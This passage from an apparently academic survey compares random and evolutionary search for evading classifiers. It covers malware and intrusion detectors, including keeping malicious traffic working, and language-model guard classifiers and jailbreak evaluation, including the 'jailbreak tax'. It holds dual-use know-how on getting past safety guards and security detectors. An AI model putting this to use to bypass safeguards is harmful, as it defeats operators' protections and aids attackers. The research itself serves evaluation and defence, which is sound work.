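In *Don't Search for a Search Method*, Berger, Riezler and colleagues (2021) added the random baseline that the previous year's benchmark lacked. Their simplest persistent method picks a random word, tries one random permitted substitute, and keeps it if the score improves. It repeats this until the classifier changes its label or the attempts run out. On film reviews under the strict rules, it succeeded on 17.3% of texts with about 15 queries each, while the swarm succeeded on 22.0% with about 2,460.

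The strict rules explain most of this. Words in the table of similar words had an average of 0.72 permitted substitutes, and those with at least one averaged fewer than three. With so few options, picking at random finds much of what a careful search would.

Without the rules, the differences in success rate also vanished, but this time because the attacks almost always succeeded. The swarm succeeded on every film review, and the persistent random method succeeded on 98.7%, still with only about 16 queries. But the random method changed 37% of the words, compared with about 10% for the swarm. If the text has to stay readable, the swarm may be the better choice even though it is slower, which the success rates alone don't show. Berger and colleagues conclude that the benchmark's classifiers were too easy to fool and its rules too strict for useful research on search methods. Unlike the other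 methods, their random method could change the same word more than once, which gave it an advantage.

The random methods in this study and at West Point both used the classifier's score to decide which candidates to keep. Their results suggest that a search gets much of its benefit from scoring candidates and keeping the better ones, and less from crossover or velocities.

### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

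These experiments used classifiers that are small and old by current standards. In a newer experiment, evolution seems to do far better than random search. In *SAGE-5GC*, Manca, Scano and colleagues (2026) attacked 16 detectors for the core of a 5G mobile network. The detectors learn what normal traffic looks like and flag whatever departs from it. Random search never evaded 14 of the 16. Differential evolution, which makes new candidates by adding scaled differences between existing ones, evaded 11 of them at least 98% of the time.

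However, random search had only one draw per packet, while the evolutionary methods had up to 100 tries. This difference matters a lot because a method that works on 3% of single draws will succeed at least once in 100 draws about 95% of the time.

A rough calculation from the paper's figures suggests that the budget is still not the whole explanation. The test set had 1,085 attack packets. Four of the detectors were ensembles, which combine several simpler detectors, and they caught practically all of them. No random draw evaded any of the four. After 1,085 failures, the true chance of success per draw could plausibly be about 0.3% at most. At that rate, 100 draws would succeed on about 26% of packets, far below the 98% or more that differential evolution reached. This calculation assumes that the draws were independent and covered the whole test set, and it can't replace actually running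 random search with 100 tries.

How the detectors prepared their data also had a large effect on evasion. When Manca and colleagues rescaled the inputs so that extreme values counted for less, evasion fell from at least 98% to zero on three detectors. After rescaling, success could also depend heavily on which evolutionary algorithm was used. Against one detector, differential evolution succeeded on 98.4% of packets, while an evolution strategy, which relies more on random mutation, succeeded on 1.3%.

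Genetic search has also beaten random generation in a neighbouring field. *AdvNet* (2026) describes a search for network conditions that expose performance problems in the protocols that control how fast computers send data. Across twenty pairs of protocols, the genetic algorithm consistently found conditions that exposed worse problems than random generation did. The search did not involve a classifier, and it could use a protocol's performance as a graded signal.

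In many recent evolutionary searches, a language model reads an earlier candidate and writes a new one, instead of the search mutating candidates blindly. Each proposal is much better but takes much more compute. Most evidence on whether evolution helps when a language model writes the candidates comes from programming tasks, and it's mixed.

*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) compared an evolutionary system, ShinkaEvolve, with two simple methods on nine mathematical problems, with a budget of $20 per method per problem. The first method asks a language model for many independent programs and keeps the best. It matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four problems. The second shows the model a random selection of earlier programs that ran without error, regardless of score, and it matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on six. ShinkaEvolve had only one run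 per problem because of the cost, so the exact counts could change.

Here too, the search space mattered more than the search method. On one problem, where lower is better, every method improved the known bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues then restated the problem so the search covered a larger class of functions, and every method reached 0.3482. Hints in the instructions also mattered. On another problem, ShinkaEvolve reached a known result in all three runs with an expert's hints and in one of three runs without them.

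*Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs* (2026) reports the opposite result. The task was to write small programs that divide up a mobile network's capacity, and each method got 64 proposals from the same language model. Plain prompting improved little after the first few proposals, while evolution kept getting better. Both findings may be right. Selection adds little if a model's first attempts already come close to the best achievable score, but it can help a lot when a good solution needs several improvements in a row.

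Rankings can also reverse as the budget grows. Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution or Illusion?*, varied both the number of starting points and the number of rounds for three evolutionary strategies on five tasks. On one task, the strategy that ranked worst with one starting point was the best with forty. Most papers report only one setting, so a different setting might have produced a different winner.

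Counting proposals isn't entirely fair either, because the language model has to read more text when a proposal includes earlier candidates. *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (2026) therefore compares evolution with independent sampling at equal numbers of tokens. It also reports that rerunning the winning programs as a check eliminated a headline result that had appeared five times better, along with the ranking based on it. Selection had favoured programs that exploited a flaw in the scoring. In a search for evasive inputs, the equivalent is a candidate that gets past the classifier but no longer works, and a stronger search may find more of those too.

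### Evidence closer to guard classifiers

Evolutionary search has also done well in tests of language models themselves. *How Toxic Can You Get?* (Corbo, Bancale and colleagues, 2025) introduces EvoTox, a tool that searches for ordinary-sounding requests to which a model gives offensive answers. In each round, a second language model rewrites the current request in five ways, and a toxicity classifier scores the answers. The highest-scoring rewrite replaces the current request unless it scores lower than that request. EvoTox doesn't use crossover, because Corbo and colleagues found that recombining requests doesn't suit the problem.

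EvoTox and random search each had 50 tests per run, with 100 runs for each pair of models, and EvoTox did better in every comparison. A randomly chosen EvoTox run had more than a 90% chance of finding a more toxic answer than a randomly chosen run of random search. But random search could only draw requests from a fixed collection, while EvoTox could write new ones. A fairer baseline would rewrite requests in the same way but ignore the scores, which would separate the value of rewriting from the value of selection. The aim also differed from evasion, because EvoTox used the classifier to measure harm rather than as a guard to get past.

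*HogVul* (2026) comes closer in one respect, because its targets are language models that classify computer code by whether it has security flaws. The paper recommends a particle swarm over greedy and genetic search, and supports this with plots in which the swarm's candidates gather in one region and end up more alike than those of the other methods. The plots are evidence that the swarm converges, but not that it evades the classifiers more often. A swarm can converge on a mediocre candidate, and the genetic algorithm's more varied candidates might help a tester who wants to find many different weaknesses.

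No published study appears to have run a particle swarm, a GAN or the intrusion-detection researchers' own genetic algorithm on a guard classifier, but other genetic searches have been tried. *Bypassing Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Detection in LLM Guardrails* (Hackett, Birch and colleagues, 2025) tested several methods on six guards, and a 2018 genetic algorithm for text was one of the less effective. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) describes a genetic search against several kinds of safeguard, including a guard model that was impractical to query for every candidate. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025) found that adaptive attacks, one of them search-based, could bypass all 12 published language model defences it tested.

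In the first two of these studies, the competing attacks also made different kinds of changes to the text. Like the early papers on text classifiers, these studies therefore don't separate the effect of the algorithm from that of the search space, and they don't show whether evolution would beat repeated random rewriting on a guard. The query budget matters more here than it did at West Point, because running a guard model takes more computation than running the four small classifiers that scored each row there. A method that needs thousands of scores per input may be practical for traffic records but not for long conversations.

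## What it costs to keep malicious traffic and programs working

A search that rewards only evasion will keep candidates that can no longer do any harm. To exclude them, researchers have to define what it means for an altered attack to work, restrict the search accordingly, and check the results. Studies that publish evasion rates vary widely in how thoroughly they do this. Researchers calculated some of the rates from rows of numbers without ever turning them into traffic, and a few from attacks they ran.

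### The search with its constraints written out

Pierazzi and colleagues turned their four kinds of constraint into conditions that a computer or a person can test. Let $z$ be the original malicious object, $T$ a sequence of changes and $T(z)$ the altered object, whose row of features is $\varphi(T(z))$. Let $f$ be the classifier's score for "malicious" minus its score for "harmless", so that an object evades the classifier when $f$ is below zero. The attacker's problem is then

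$$\min_{T \in \mathcal{T}} \; f(\varphi(T(z)))$$

subject to

$$\tau(z, T(z)) = 1 \;\; \forall \tau \in \Upsilon, \qquad \pi(T(z)) = 1 \;\; \forall \pi \in \Pi, \qquad A(T(z)) = T(z) \;\; \forall A \in \Lambda.$$

The set $\mathcal{T}$ contains the changes the attacker can make automatically. $\Upsilon$ is a suite of tests that compare the altered object with the original, where 1 means a pass. A typical test gives both programs the same input and checks that their outputs match. $\Pi$ contains tests of whether the altered object looks genuine, which usually need a human judge. $\Lambda$ contains the cleaning steps the altered object may go through before classification, and each step must leave it unchanged.

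A program counts as "working" here if it passes the tests in $\Upsilon$, though it may still fail at something they don't cover. The choice of tests depends on what the attacker needs. One attacker may care only that the malicious code still runs, while another also wants the program's behaviour to look harmless to tools that monitor it as it runs.

The condition on cleaning rules out some attacks that would succeed under looser definitions. For example, Xu and colleagues' search found that PDFrate relies on the number of fonts in a file. Pierazzi and colleagues consider dependence on this feature a weakness of the attack, because a cleaning step could remove the fonts, and such brittle features are usually the first to change when someone improves the classifier.

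The four constraints together are called $\Gamma$. They imply a set of rules about rows, $\Omega$, such as "this entry may rise but not fall". $\Omega$ is looser than $\Gamma$ because some of the constraints have no equivalent in the table. For example, if size is not among the features, no rule about rows can require the altered program to be about as large as a normal one.

### What the two theorems establish

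The first theorem concerns what must be true if a valid evasive object exists. Writing $x$ for the original row and $\delta \models \Omega$ for "the change $\delta$ obeys the rules about rows", the condition is

$$\exists\, \delta \models \Omega : \; f(x + \delta) < 0.$$

To prove this, suppose some valid sequence of changes gets an object past the classifier. Each change moves the object's row, and these moves add up to a single change $\delta$. The rules about rows permit everything that the full constraints permit, so they permit $\delta$. The row $x + \delta$ evades the classifier because it is the row of an object that does. Pierazzi and colleagues base their advice to search the table first on this result.

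The second theorem adds a condition under which an evasive row is enough:

$$\forall\, \delta \models \Omega \;\; \exists\, T : \; T(z) \models \Gamma \;\text{ and }\; \varphi(T(z)) = x + \delta.$$

If the attacker can make every permitted change to the row exactly, in a valid object and with no side effects, then given an evasive row, the attacker can change the object's features one at a time until they match that row.

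The second condition is much stronger than an attack needs, so a classifier isn't safe just because the condition fails. Suppose 1,000 permitted rows evade a classifier, but the attacker can build valid objects for only three of the permitted rows. The condition fails badly. The attack can still succeed if at least one of those three rows is among the 1,000, and is impossible otherwise. Pierazzi and colleagues require every change to be achievable because an attacker may not know which transformation leads to a particular row.

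A corollary covers the intermediate cases, where the attacker can produce a real input for every permitted change to only some of the features. The attacker can then search over those features alone, using the feature table. This would justify the lists of changeable features in many traffic studies if the attacker could change each listed feature without disturbing the rest, but with traffic they often can't.

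### Changing one number changes others

A flow is the set of packets exchanged in one connection. A flow with 10 packets and 5,000 bytes has a mean packet size of 500 bytes. Suppose a search finds that the detector would pass this flow if the mean were 200, and changes only the recorded mean. The new record describes traffic that can't exist, because 5,000 divided by 10 isn't 200.

There are several ways to get a real flow with a mean of 200 bytes. The sender could cut the content to 2,000 bytes, or keep it and add 20 packets of 50 bytes each:

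| | Original flow | Row from the search | Less content | More packets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Packets | 10 | 10 | 10 | 30 |
| Bytes | 5,000 | 5,000 | 2,000 | 6,000 |
| Mean packet size | 500 | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Packets per second | 5 | 5 | 5 | 15 |
| Bytes per second | 2,500 | 2,500 | 1,000 | 3,000 |

Cutting the content discards three fifths of it, perhaps including the attack. Adding packets keeps the content but triples the packet rate, which may look suspicious. The sender could bring the packet rate back down by stretching the flow to 6 seconds, but the byte rate would then fall to 1,000 bytes per second, making a flooding attack much less effective.

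In the notation of Pierazzi and colleagues, the search chose a change $\delta$ of −300 in one entry. The last column also includes the side effects $\eta$, which are 20 more packets, 1,000 more bytes, and higher rates of both. If the search had found the best permitted row, side effects can only lower the classifier's confidence in "harmless" or leave it unchanged. If the search stopped just past the boundary, they may also raise it.

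Pierazzi and colleagues list side effects as zero for the attacks they reviewed on images, audio and text, and as nonzero for those on JavaScript programs and Android apps. Traffic is more like programs than text in this respect.

### Lists, rules and replay

Researchers check in three main ways whether altered traffic could exist and still do its job. The weakest check is a list of the features a search may change. Alhajjar and colleagues allowed changes to 29 feature entries on NSL-KDD and to 23 of 196 on UNSW-NB15. They sent no traffic, so their evasion rates apply only to altered dataset rows. A list can keep a search from switching a flow's protocol, but with only a list, two changeable entries can still contradict each other, as the mean and the totals do in the example above.

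Some recent work doesn't restrict which features an attack may change. In *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models*, Nassiri, Challa and colleagues (2026) let their attack change every feature of two traffic datasets and limited only the size of each change. They say that their results measure a weakness of the models and don't show that anyone could send the traffic. For comparison, they also tried random noise of the same maximum size. On one dataset, the attack flipped 64.7% of the correct labels given by XGBoost, a standard classifier for tables, and noise flipped 26.1%. On the other dataset, with the largest changes allowed, noise fooled a newer model, TabICL, almost as often as the attack did. When a search can change every feature, a flipped label may show only that the row no longer resembles real traffic.

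Rules on dependent features are stricter. *A Novel and Practical Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) sorts 76 features of a traffic dataset into three groups. The attack may change five of them: the duration, and the number of packets and bytes in each direction. It recalculates eight more from those five, including the mean packet size, and leaves the other 63 unchanged. These rules would have prevented the impossible mean.

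But they don't catch everything. The software that computes these features also reports the average gap between packets, which is not among the eight. In the original flow, 10 packets over 2 seconds leave nine gaps averaging 0.22 seconds. If the search raises the count to 30 packets and keeps the duration, the 29 gaps must average 0.07 seconds. If the row still lists 0.22, the flow would have to last more than 6 seconds, not 2. The five free features also include the packets and bytes the target sends back, which an attacker can influence only indirectly.

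Rules of this kind also don't check whether an attack still works. A row can be consistent in every entry and still describe a password-guessing attack that no longer sends any guesses.

The strongest of the three checks is to replay the altered traffic through a test network and observe whether the attack still has its effect. Replay is the closest counterpart to the oracle that Xu and colleagues used for PDF files. It takes more work because each attack needs a suitable target, and it can reveal only the effects that the target can show.

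### What happened when the traffic ran

Han and colleagues' attack combines a GAN with a particle swarm and gets no feedback from the detector. The GAN trains on traffic the attacker has collected. The swarm never deletes or reorders the original packets. It can add at most half as many packets as there were originally, and the modified traffic can last at most five times as long as the original.

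Their main target was Kitsune, a published detector that learns what normal traffic looks like and flags departures from it. The evasion rates below cover only malicious traffic that Kitsune had caught before the alteration. The middle columns compare an attacker who knows exactly which features the detector computes with one who knows none of them.

| Attack | Evasion, all features known | Evasion, no features known | Effect on replay | Cost to the attack |
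|---|---|---|---|---|
| Botnet scan for devices | 99.4% | 83.5% | Found the same 8 open devices | Took 3.0 times as long |
| Fuzzing (sending malformed inputs to find faults) | 98.7% | 82.7% | No direct measurement | None in time; 24% shorter |
| Port scan | 97.7% | 35.6% | Found the same 3 open ports | Took 4.1 times as long |
| Flood from one source (SSDP) | 78.5% | 53.2% | No direct measurement | 39% less bandwidth |
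| Password guessing | 71.8% | 49.5% | No direct measurement; sent all 60 guesses | Took 4.0 times as long |
| Flood from many sources (DDoS) | 55.9% | 33.1% | No direct measurement | 36% less bandwidth |

Evasion exceeded 97% on half of the traffic sets, and it ranged from 33% to 83% even when the attacker didn't know the features. These results are much better grounded than evasion rates for rows of data, because the search produced traffic that the researchers could send. Evasion was 20 to 30 points lower in most cases under a tighter budget for keeping the attack working, which allowed at most a fifth as many extra packets and twice the duration.

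The DDoS result shows why a better fitness score may not be enough to evade a detector. The alterations cut the detector's anomaly score by more than 99.99% on average, yet it still caught 44% of the traffic it had caught before. The original traffic had scored so far above the detection threshold that the permitted changes couldn't bring all of it below that level.

Han and colleagues report that the attack's effect stayed the same in every case, but they measured it directly only for the two scans. They couldn't test whether the password-guessing attack found the password, though they point out that every original guess was still in the traffic. Their inference is reasonable, since the same guesses should reach the same result more slowly.

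Altering the DDoS traffic to evade detection cut it from 107 to 68 megabits per second. Han and colleagues regard the loss as acceptable because it stays within the attacker's budget. That argument is less convincing for floods, where bandwidth is a large part of what the attack does. A server that fails at 80 megabits per second would have failed under the original attack but survived the altered one. An attacker could make up the difference only by using more machines.

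The high evasion rates also depend on the detector. Han and colleagues tested the botnet traffic against eleven other combinations of features and classifier. Evasion ranged from 31% to 85%, with a median of about 40%. When they kept Kitsune's classifier but gave it features computed over whole flows instead of packet by packet, evasion fell from 99.4% to 38.9%. A rate measured against one detector is therefore weak evidence about intrusion detectors in general, even when the traffic is real.

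An earlier attack that permitted similar changes and could use the detector's own scores did worse than Han and colleagues' attack in every combination they tested on botnet and DDoS traffic. On Kitsune's botnet traffic the difference was small, 95.0% against 99.4%. Access to the scores should make a search stronger, so the earlier attack probably used them poorly.

### Building the flow packet by packet

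*PLAA* (You, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) objects to the usual repairs because locking most of the features leaves the attack few to change, and correcting a row after the search can undo the evasion. It instead alters packets one at a time and recomputes the flow's features after each step. The mean packet size then always agrees with the packet and byte counts, because the software computes all three from the same packets.

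They use reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward. The reward rises as the detector's estimate moves towards "harmless" and falls as the flow's rate drifts from that of the original attack. Training therefore needs many outputs from the detector, but Han and colleagues' attack does not.

The evasion rate averaged 92.78% across five types of attack and six detectors, and no combination fell below 87%. You et al. excluded fast floods, arguing that such attacks don't need to evade detection. Han et al. found the greatest loss of function in floods.

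Constructing traffic at the packet level largely solves the problem of rows that contradict themselves, but the attack may still fail. You et al. set out what each attack needs. For example, password guessing needs a high rate, while a slow denial-of-service attack, which ties up a server with unfinished requests, needs a low one. They then measured how much the evasive traffic differed from the original in packet length, timing and rate.

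For both of these attacks, the property that shifted most was rate, which is listed as a requirement for them to work. Depending on the detector, the rate differed by an average of 40% to 76% for password guessing and 33% to 63% for the slow attack. The method can only lengthen packets, which tends to raise the rate of an attack that is supposed to be slow.

A password-guessing attack still works at half speed, and a slow attack may be able to speed up. The scores can't show whether a modified attack still works, because they measure distance from the original traffic and have no threshold for when the attack stops working. Replaying the traffic, as Han and colleagues did for the scans, would be a better test.

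### The price for programs

The best evidence on what it takes to keep malicious programs working comes from an Android experiment by Pierazzi and colleagues. They used about 170,000 apps and attacked two versions of DREBIN, a detector that adds up weighted features of an app's code. One version was hardened by spreading the weight over more features, so an attacker has to change more of them. They added pieces of code from harmless apps and kept that code from running, which was meant to leave the malicious behaviour unchanged.

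Every altered app that the software managed to build evaded the detector it targeted, but some builds failed. Against the ordinary detector, 10.5% failed when the attack only had to get just past it, and 15% failed when the attack aimed for a comfortable margin. Against the hardened detector, the figures were 19.6% and 26.7%. Pierazzi and colleagues attribute all of these failures to bugs in a research tool and exclude them when calculating their 100% success rate. They may be right, and a better tool might build every app. Still, failures became more common as the attack had to add more, as we would expect under the function view.

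They also installed each altered app and started it on a simulated phone. This test shows only that the app still starts. Their claim that its malicious part still works is based mainly on how they built the altered app.

The hardened detector increased the attacker's work less than the number of changed features suggests. The attacker had to add more features, but one piece of real code brings many with it, so the finished apps differed little in size and complexity from those made to evade the ordinary detector. Adding the code usually took less than 100 seconds and never more than about 33 minutes. Pierazzi and colleagues conclude that measuring an attacker's effort by the change in features overestimates the strength of the defence.

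How hard it is to keep a malicious program working depends heavily on which changes the attacker can make. Pierazzi and colleagues describe an earlier attack on Android detectors that broke most of the apps it altered, on average after about ten changes. Evading the hardened detector takes more than fifty. The need to keep apps working would probably have stopped nearly every attempt with the earlier method, but Pierazzi and colleagues' own method got most of the apps past the detector.

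### When no working variant evades

Rullo (2026), in *Phantomware*, argues that such a search can be hopeless from the start. Let $\mathcal{V}(m)$ be all the variants of a malicious program $m$ that preserve its function, and let a detector $D$ return 1 for malicious and 0 for harmless. The working evasive variants are then

$$\mathcal{E}(m, D) = \{\, m' \in \mathcal{V}(m) \mid D(m') = 0 \,\}.$$

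If the detector recognises every working variant, the set $\mathcal{E}$ is empty and no search can succeed. Rullo adds that even when the set isn't empty, no fixed number of steps is enough for every combination of program, detector and attack method.

Both claims are correct, but they are of little use for understanding real detectors. A detector that labels every file malicious makes $\mathcal{E}$ empty for every program, but nobody would use it because it also blocks every harmless file. The argument doesn't address the important question of whether a detector that lets ordinary software through can leave most malicious programs without a working evasive variant. The second claim is just as weak in practice, because a modest number of steps could be enough for nearly all existing programs. The reasoning uses nothing specific to malware, so it applies equally to requests and guard classifiers,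 with the same limitation.

Rullo's experiment applied 11 techniques to 285 malicious Windows programs, five from each of 57 families, with a neural network as the target. Together, the techniques failed to produce an evasive variant for only 1.7% of the programs, so only about five might have none. The techniques produced 4,336 variants in total, or about 15 per program. Rullo gives the combined yield as 1.383 variants per program and calls it low, but that figure is the average for a single technique.

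Even the five failures may not mean that no working evasive version exists, since the searches ran for at most 80 rounds. A failure by a single technique is even weaker evidence. Five of the techniques used the same genetic algorithm but differed in which parts of the file they could change. The least successful of these failed on 99% of the programs and the most successful on 3.5%. Testing only the least successful would have made evasion seem almost impossible. As in the comparisons of search methods for text, the permitted changes mattered far more than the algorithm.

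The 1.7% figure may also be too low, because nobody ran the variants to check that they still worked. The techniques aim to preserve function, but Rullo acknowledges that such checks could reduce the number of usable variants. The experiment shows that evasive files are common for this detector, but not how many of them still work.

The contents of $\mathcal{V}(m)$ depend on how broadly one defines the program's function. Rullo gives the example of ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files and demands payment. A later version may do this in a different way, and behave differently while it runs, but still serve the attacker. A test that requires identical behaviour would exclude that version, so $\mathcal{V}(m)$ may be empty under the strict test but have members under the test the attacker cares about.

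The first theorem is a better way to establish that the set is empty than waiting for searches to fail. Suppose a detector adds up weighted features and labels any total above zero malicious, a program scores 3, and the attacker can only add features. If all the features that would lower the score together contribute −2.3, the lowest possible total is 0.7. No permitted row evades the detector, so no working variant does either. This conclusion is only as reliable as the rules about rows, because a single change that they wrongly exclude could let the program evade detection.

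## What it costs to keep a request understood and its answer useful

An attacker who alters malicious traffic can say what the traffic still has to do. A scan has to find the open ports, and a flood has to stop the server. It's less obvious what it means for a reworded request to a language model to still work. Researchers have applied three tests, and a request can pass one and fail the others.

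Suppose an operator has told a model to refuse all biology questions, and somebody alters the question "Which enzyme unwinds DNA?" to get an answer anyway. The first test is whether people who read the altered question would find the same meaning in it. The second is whether the model understands it, and a reply about who discovered DNA would show that it didn't. The third is whether the answer is correct, since a model can understand the question and still name an enzyme other than helicase. A question disguised so heavily that no person could read it fails the first test, but the model may still reply "helicase".

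An attacker trying to get a request past a guard classifier needs the model to understand the request and answer it correctly, but usually doesn't need other people to be able to read it. Most of the early evidence on altered text concerns human readers, so the limits it describes may be stricter than those the attacker faces.

### Text that people have to read

*Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) describes four constraints on altered text. The text may have to keep its meaning, stay grammatical, differ from the original in only a few characters, or give readers no reason to suspect tampering. The attacker's purpose determines which of these matter. A student who wants a copied essay to get past a plagiarism checker needs correct grammar. Someone distributing a pirated PDF doesn't have to hide the alterations, because the people who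 download it know about them and care only about the content.

Morris and colleagues then examined two published attacks that swap words for synonyms until a classifier changes its label. One used a genetic algorithm and the other a greedy search. Both original papers reported high success rates and said that the altered texts kept their meaning. Morris and colleagues asked people to rate, from 1 to 5, how far they agreed that the meaning was kept, and proposed an average of 4 ("agree") as the pass mark. The greedy search's texts averaged 3.28 and the genetic algorithm's 2.70. In one film review, a "surprisingly romantic ride" became a "surprisingly sappy motorbike".

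Morris and colleagues next tightened the greedy attack's rules until people did agree. The attack scores the similarity of each pair of words and each pair of sentences. They used human ratings to set the lowest scores they would accept, and they rejected any change that introduced a grammatical error. The classifiers, which were versions of BERT, label reviews as positive or negative in the first three test sets and judge whether one sentence follows from another in the last two. Nobody rated the meaning in those last two sets.

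| Test set | Success, original rules (%) | Success, strict rules (%) | Meaning rating, original rules | Meaning rating, strict rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | 85.0 | 13.9 | 3.41 | 4.06 |
| Yelp reviews | 93.2 | 5.3 | 3.05 | 3.94 |
| Short film reviews | 86.6 | 10.6 | 3.37 | 4.18 |
| SNLI sentence pairs | 94.5 | 7.2 | – | – |
| MNLI sentence pairs | 95.1 | 14.8 | – | – |

Under the strict rules, the original attack's success rate fell from over 80% to under 20% on every dataset. The limit on word similarity caused most of the drop. Removing only that limit brought the rate back up to between 53% and 87%, while removing the grammar check added less than two percentage points. Most of the original attack's success had therefore come from substitutes that weren't really synonyms. Better search didn't make up for the loss, since a genetic algorithm under the same strict rules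 succeeded on only 12.0% of the short film reviews.

The function view predicts this drop, which is strikingly large. But the result applies to an attack that can only swap single words. People and current language models can keep a sentence's meaning while changing its structure and nearly all of its words. Morris and colleagues left open how well BERT would resist such paraphrases. The strict rules also reject some good candidates, as any fixed cut-off on a similarity score will. The figures in the third column are best read as measuring what this one attack could do under a cautious filter, rather than how many evasive texts with the same meaning exist.

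*How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2023), a larger survey of readers, reached a similar conclusion about the quality of the texts. It asked 378 adults to judge a mix of unaltered reviews and reviews altered by nine attacks. The readers gave 28% of the altered texts a different label from the original's. If an altered negative review looks positive to a person as well as to the classifier, the classifier hasn't really made a mistake.

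The attacks account for about 17 points of that 28%, because readers also disagreed with the official label on 11% of the unaltered reviews. There is stronger evidence that the attacks made readers suspicious. Readers thought a computer had altered 60% of the altered texts, compared with 21% of the originals. They also found the altered texts less clear, rating them 2.60 on average on a four-point scale, compared with 3.44 for the originals.

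Three of the nine attacks used evolutionary algorithms. For two of them, readers chose the original label 84% and 88% of the time, about as often as for unaltered text. For the third, a particle swarm, they did so only 64% of the time. Dyrmishi and colleagues ran every attack with its inventors' settings, including the rules on which words could replace which, so this gap doesn't show that swarms are worse at preserving meaning. The first two attacks, for example, could change at most a fifth of the words. All the texts were reviews of no more than 50 words, and readers might be more or less forgiving with a long technical document.

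### Requests that only a model has to read

Dyrmishi and colleagues were concerned about fake news, phishing and hate speech, which have to get past a classifier and then work on a human reader. An unreadable phishing email is useless even if every filter passes it. They conclude that human judgement is essential for evaluating attacks on text, except for attacks on systems that involve no people.

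A request to a guarded model comes close to that exception. The sender already knows what it means, and the model is its only other intended reader. Like the people who download the pirated PDF, the sender won't mind if the text looks strange. It doesn't matter to this attacker that readers could spot 60% of the altered reviews. The limits that cut success to under 20% may not apply either, because they exclude every change a person would object to, including those a model would read correctly.

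If so, requests can be changed in more ways than reviews could. That matters because in Yoo and colleagues' comparison of search methods on text, the rules on permitted changes affected success far more than the choice of algorithm. An attack that fails under rules suited to human readers might succeed under rules suited to a model.

An operator's staff may still review the request later if a monitor flags the conversation. They would notice a bizarre request more easily than a plain one, so Pierazzi and colleagues' plausibility constraint would apply again. A sender who wants the model to write a phishing email also needs a readable answer, even if the request can be gibberish.

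Human ratings can also be too lenient. If a rewording makes a request more polite and a little vaguer, readers may agree that it means roughly the same thing, but the model may answer the vaguer question. A high human rating is therefore neither necessary nor enough, and a tester has to read the model's answer.

### Whether the reply answers the request

The simplest way to check a reply is to search it for stock refusal phrases and count it as a success if none appear. This can count a clear refusal in slightly different words as a successful bypass, as an example in *Did the LLM Answer the Question?* (2026) shows. Asking another language model to judge the reply is better, but the same paper has a case in which the judge counted an off-topic reply as a success. *How Real is Your Jailbreak?* (2026) describes a request about physical assault that got a reply about "assault on the internet".

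The second of these papers sorts replies into five groups: refused, irrelevant, unhelpful, incorrect and successful. An irrelevant reply usually means that the model didn't understand the request, and an incorrect one means that it understood but got the answer wrong. If the guard let either exchange through, it failed, but the attacker gained little. An evasion rate would count every group except the refusals as a success for the attacker, and may count some refusals too.

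Evaluation methods can count many failed bypasses as successes. *JailMeter* (2026) counts a bypass as successful only if the reply shows a correct understanding of the request and answers it completely. It uses that standard to compare eight existing evaluation methods on the same replies. The method from HarmBench, a standard test suite for attacks on language models, agreed with the correct verdict on 79.7% of replies, but its precision was only 52.7%, so nearly half of the replies it counted as successes were failures.

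These figures also show by how much the method inflates the success rate. Let $\pi$ be the share of replies that were real successes. The method found 80.8% of those, and for every 52.7 real successes it counted, it also counted 47.3 failures. Its total error rate was 20.3%, so

$$0.203 = \pi\left(0.192 + 0.808 \times \frac{0.473}{0.527}\right),$$

which gives $\pi$ of about 22%. The method itself would have reported a success rate of about 34%. The published figures for another of the eight methods give the same 22%, and it would have reported 35%.

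An ordinary test would probably show a smaller error, because this set of replies deliberately leaves out refusals, which are easy to recognise, and concentrates on ambiguous cases. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) explains this choice and also found that the evaluation's design matters as well as the language model that carries it out. Methods that split the judgement into parts, such as by asking separately whether the model refused and how specific its answer was, agreed better with human judges.

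*Did the LLM Answer the Question?* uses a language model to try to reconstruct the request from the reply alone. If the reply answered the request, the reconstruction should usually ask for the same information. A refusal that repeats the request would pass this check, and a good answer may fit several different requests, so the method needs safeguards for both cases.

The choice of evaluation matters even more when a search uses it as a fitness score. A search scored by a flawed judge will tend to collect replies that the judge wrongly accepts, just as selection in the work on evolving code favoured programs that exploited a scoring flaw. A reply can also be relevant, complete and detailed but false, and detecting this requires checking it against the right answer.

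### Measuring the jailbreak tax

Almost nobody can check the answers to most harmful requests, because it takes expertise to tell, for example, a good weapon design from a bad one. The expert would also need to know what the model could have written without safeguards. In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) avoided both problems by making models refuse harmless questions with known answers.

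They did this in three ways. They gave some models a standing instruction to refuse questions on a topic, such as biology or mathematics, and trained others further on examples of refusals. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, they relied on the model's existing safety training and rewrote ordinary arithmetic problems to seem sinister. For example, "1 + 1" became a question about adding one bomb to another. They then bypassed the refusals and marked the answers.

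The **jailbreak tax** is the share of normal accuracy that is lost in the process. With $A_0$ for the accuracy of the original model and $A_b$ for the accuracy after the bypass,

$$\text{jailbreak tax} = \frac{A_0 - A_b}{A_0}.$$

If a model normally answers 80% of questions correctly and 60% after a bypass, the tax is 25%, because the drop of 20 percentage points is a quarter of its normal accuracy.

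Nikolić and colleagues calculate $A_b$ only over the questions that got an answer, so that the tax doesn't depend on how often the bypass works. Suppose a bypass gets answers to 50 of 100 questions, and 30 of those answers are right. Then $A_b$ is 60%, and the tax is still 25%. But the attacker has 30 correct answers, where an unguarded model would have given 80. Measuring what an attacker gains therefore requires both the tax and the success rate.

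Some of the eight bypasses in the study barely reduced accuracy, while the largest relative drop was 92%, on mathematics. The middle-sized of three Llama models normally solved 94% of a set of grade-school problems, so a 92% drop would leave a model like that solving about 7.5%. On the disguised arithmetic problems, where the refusals came from Claude's real safety training, the largest drop was 26%.

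A bypassed model can give a wrong answer that looks right. In one example, the correct difference between two workers' earnings was 20 kilograms. The model wrote out detailed reasoning but made a mistake in an intermediate step and answered 7. A sender who couldn't have solved the problem would have had no reason to doubt that answer. Sharma and colleagues expect people without training who want help with weapons to be in the same position.

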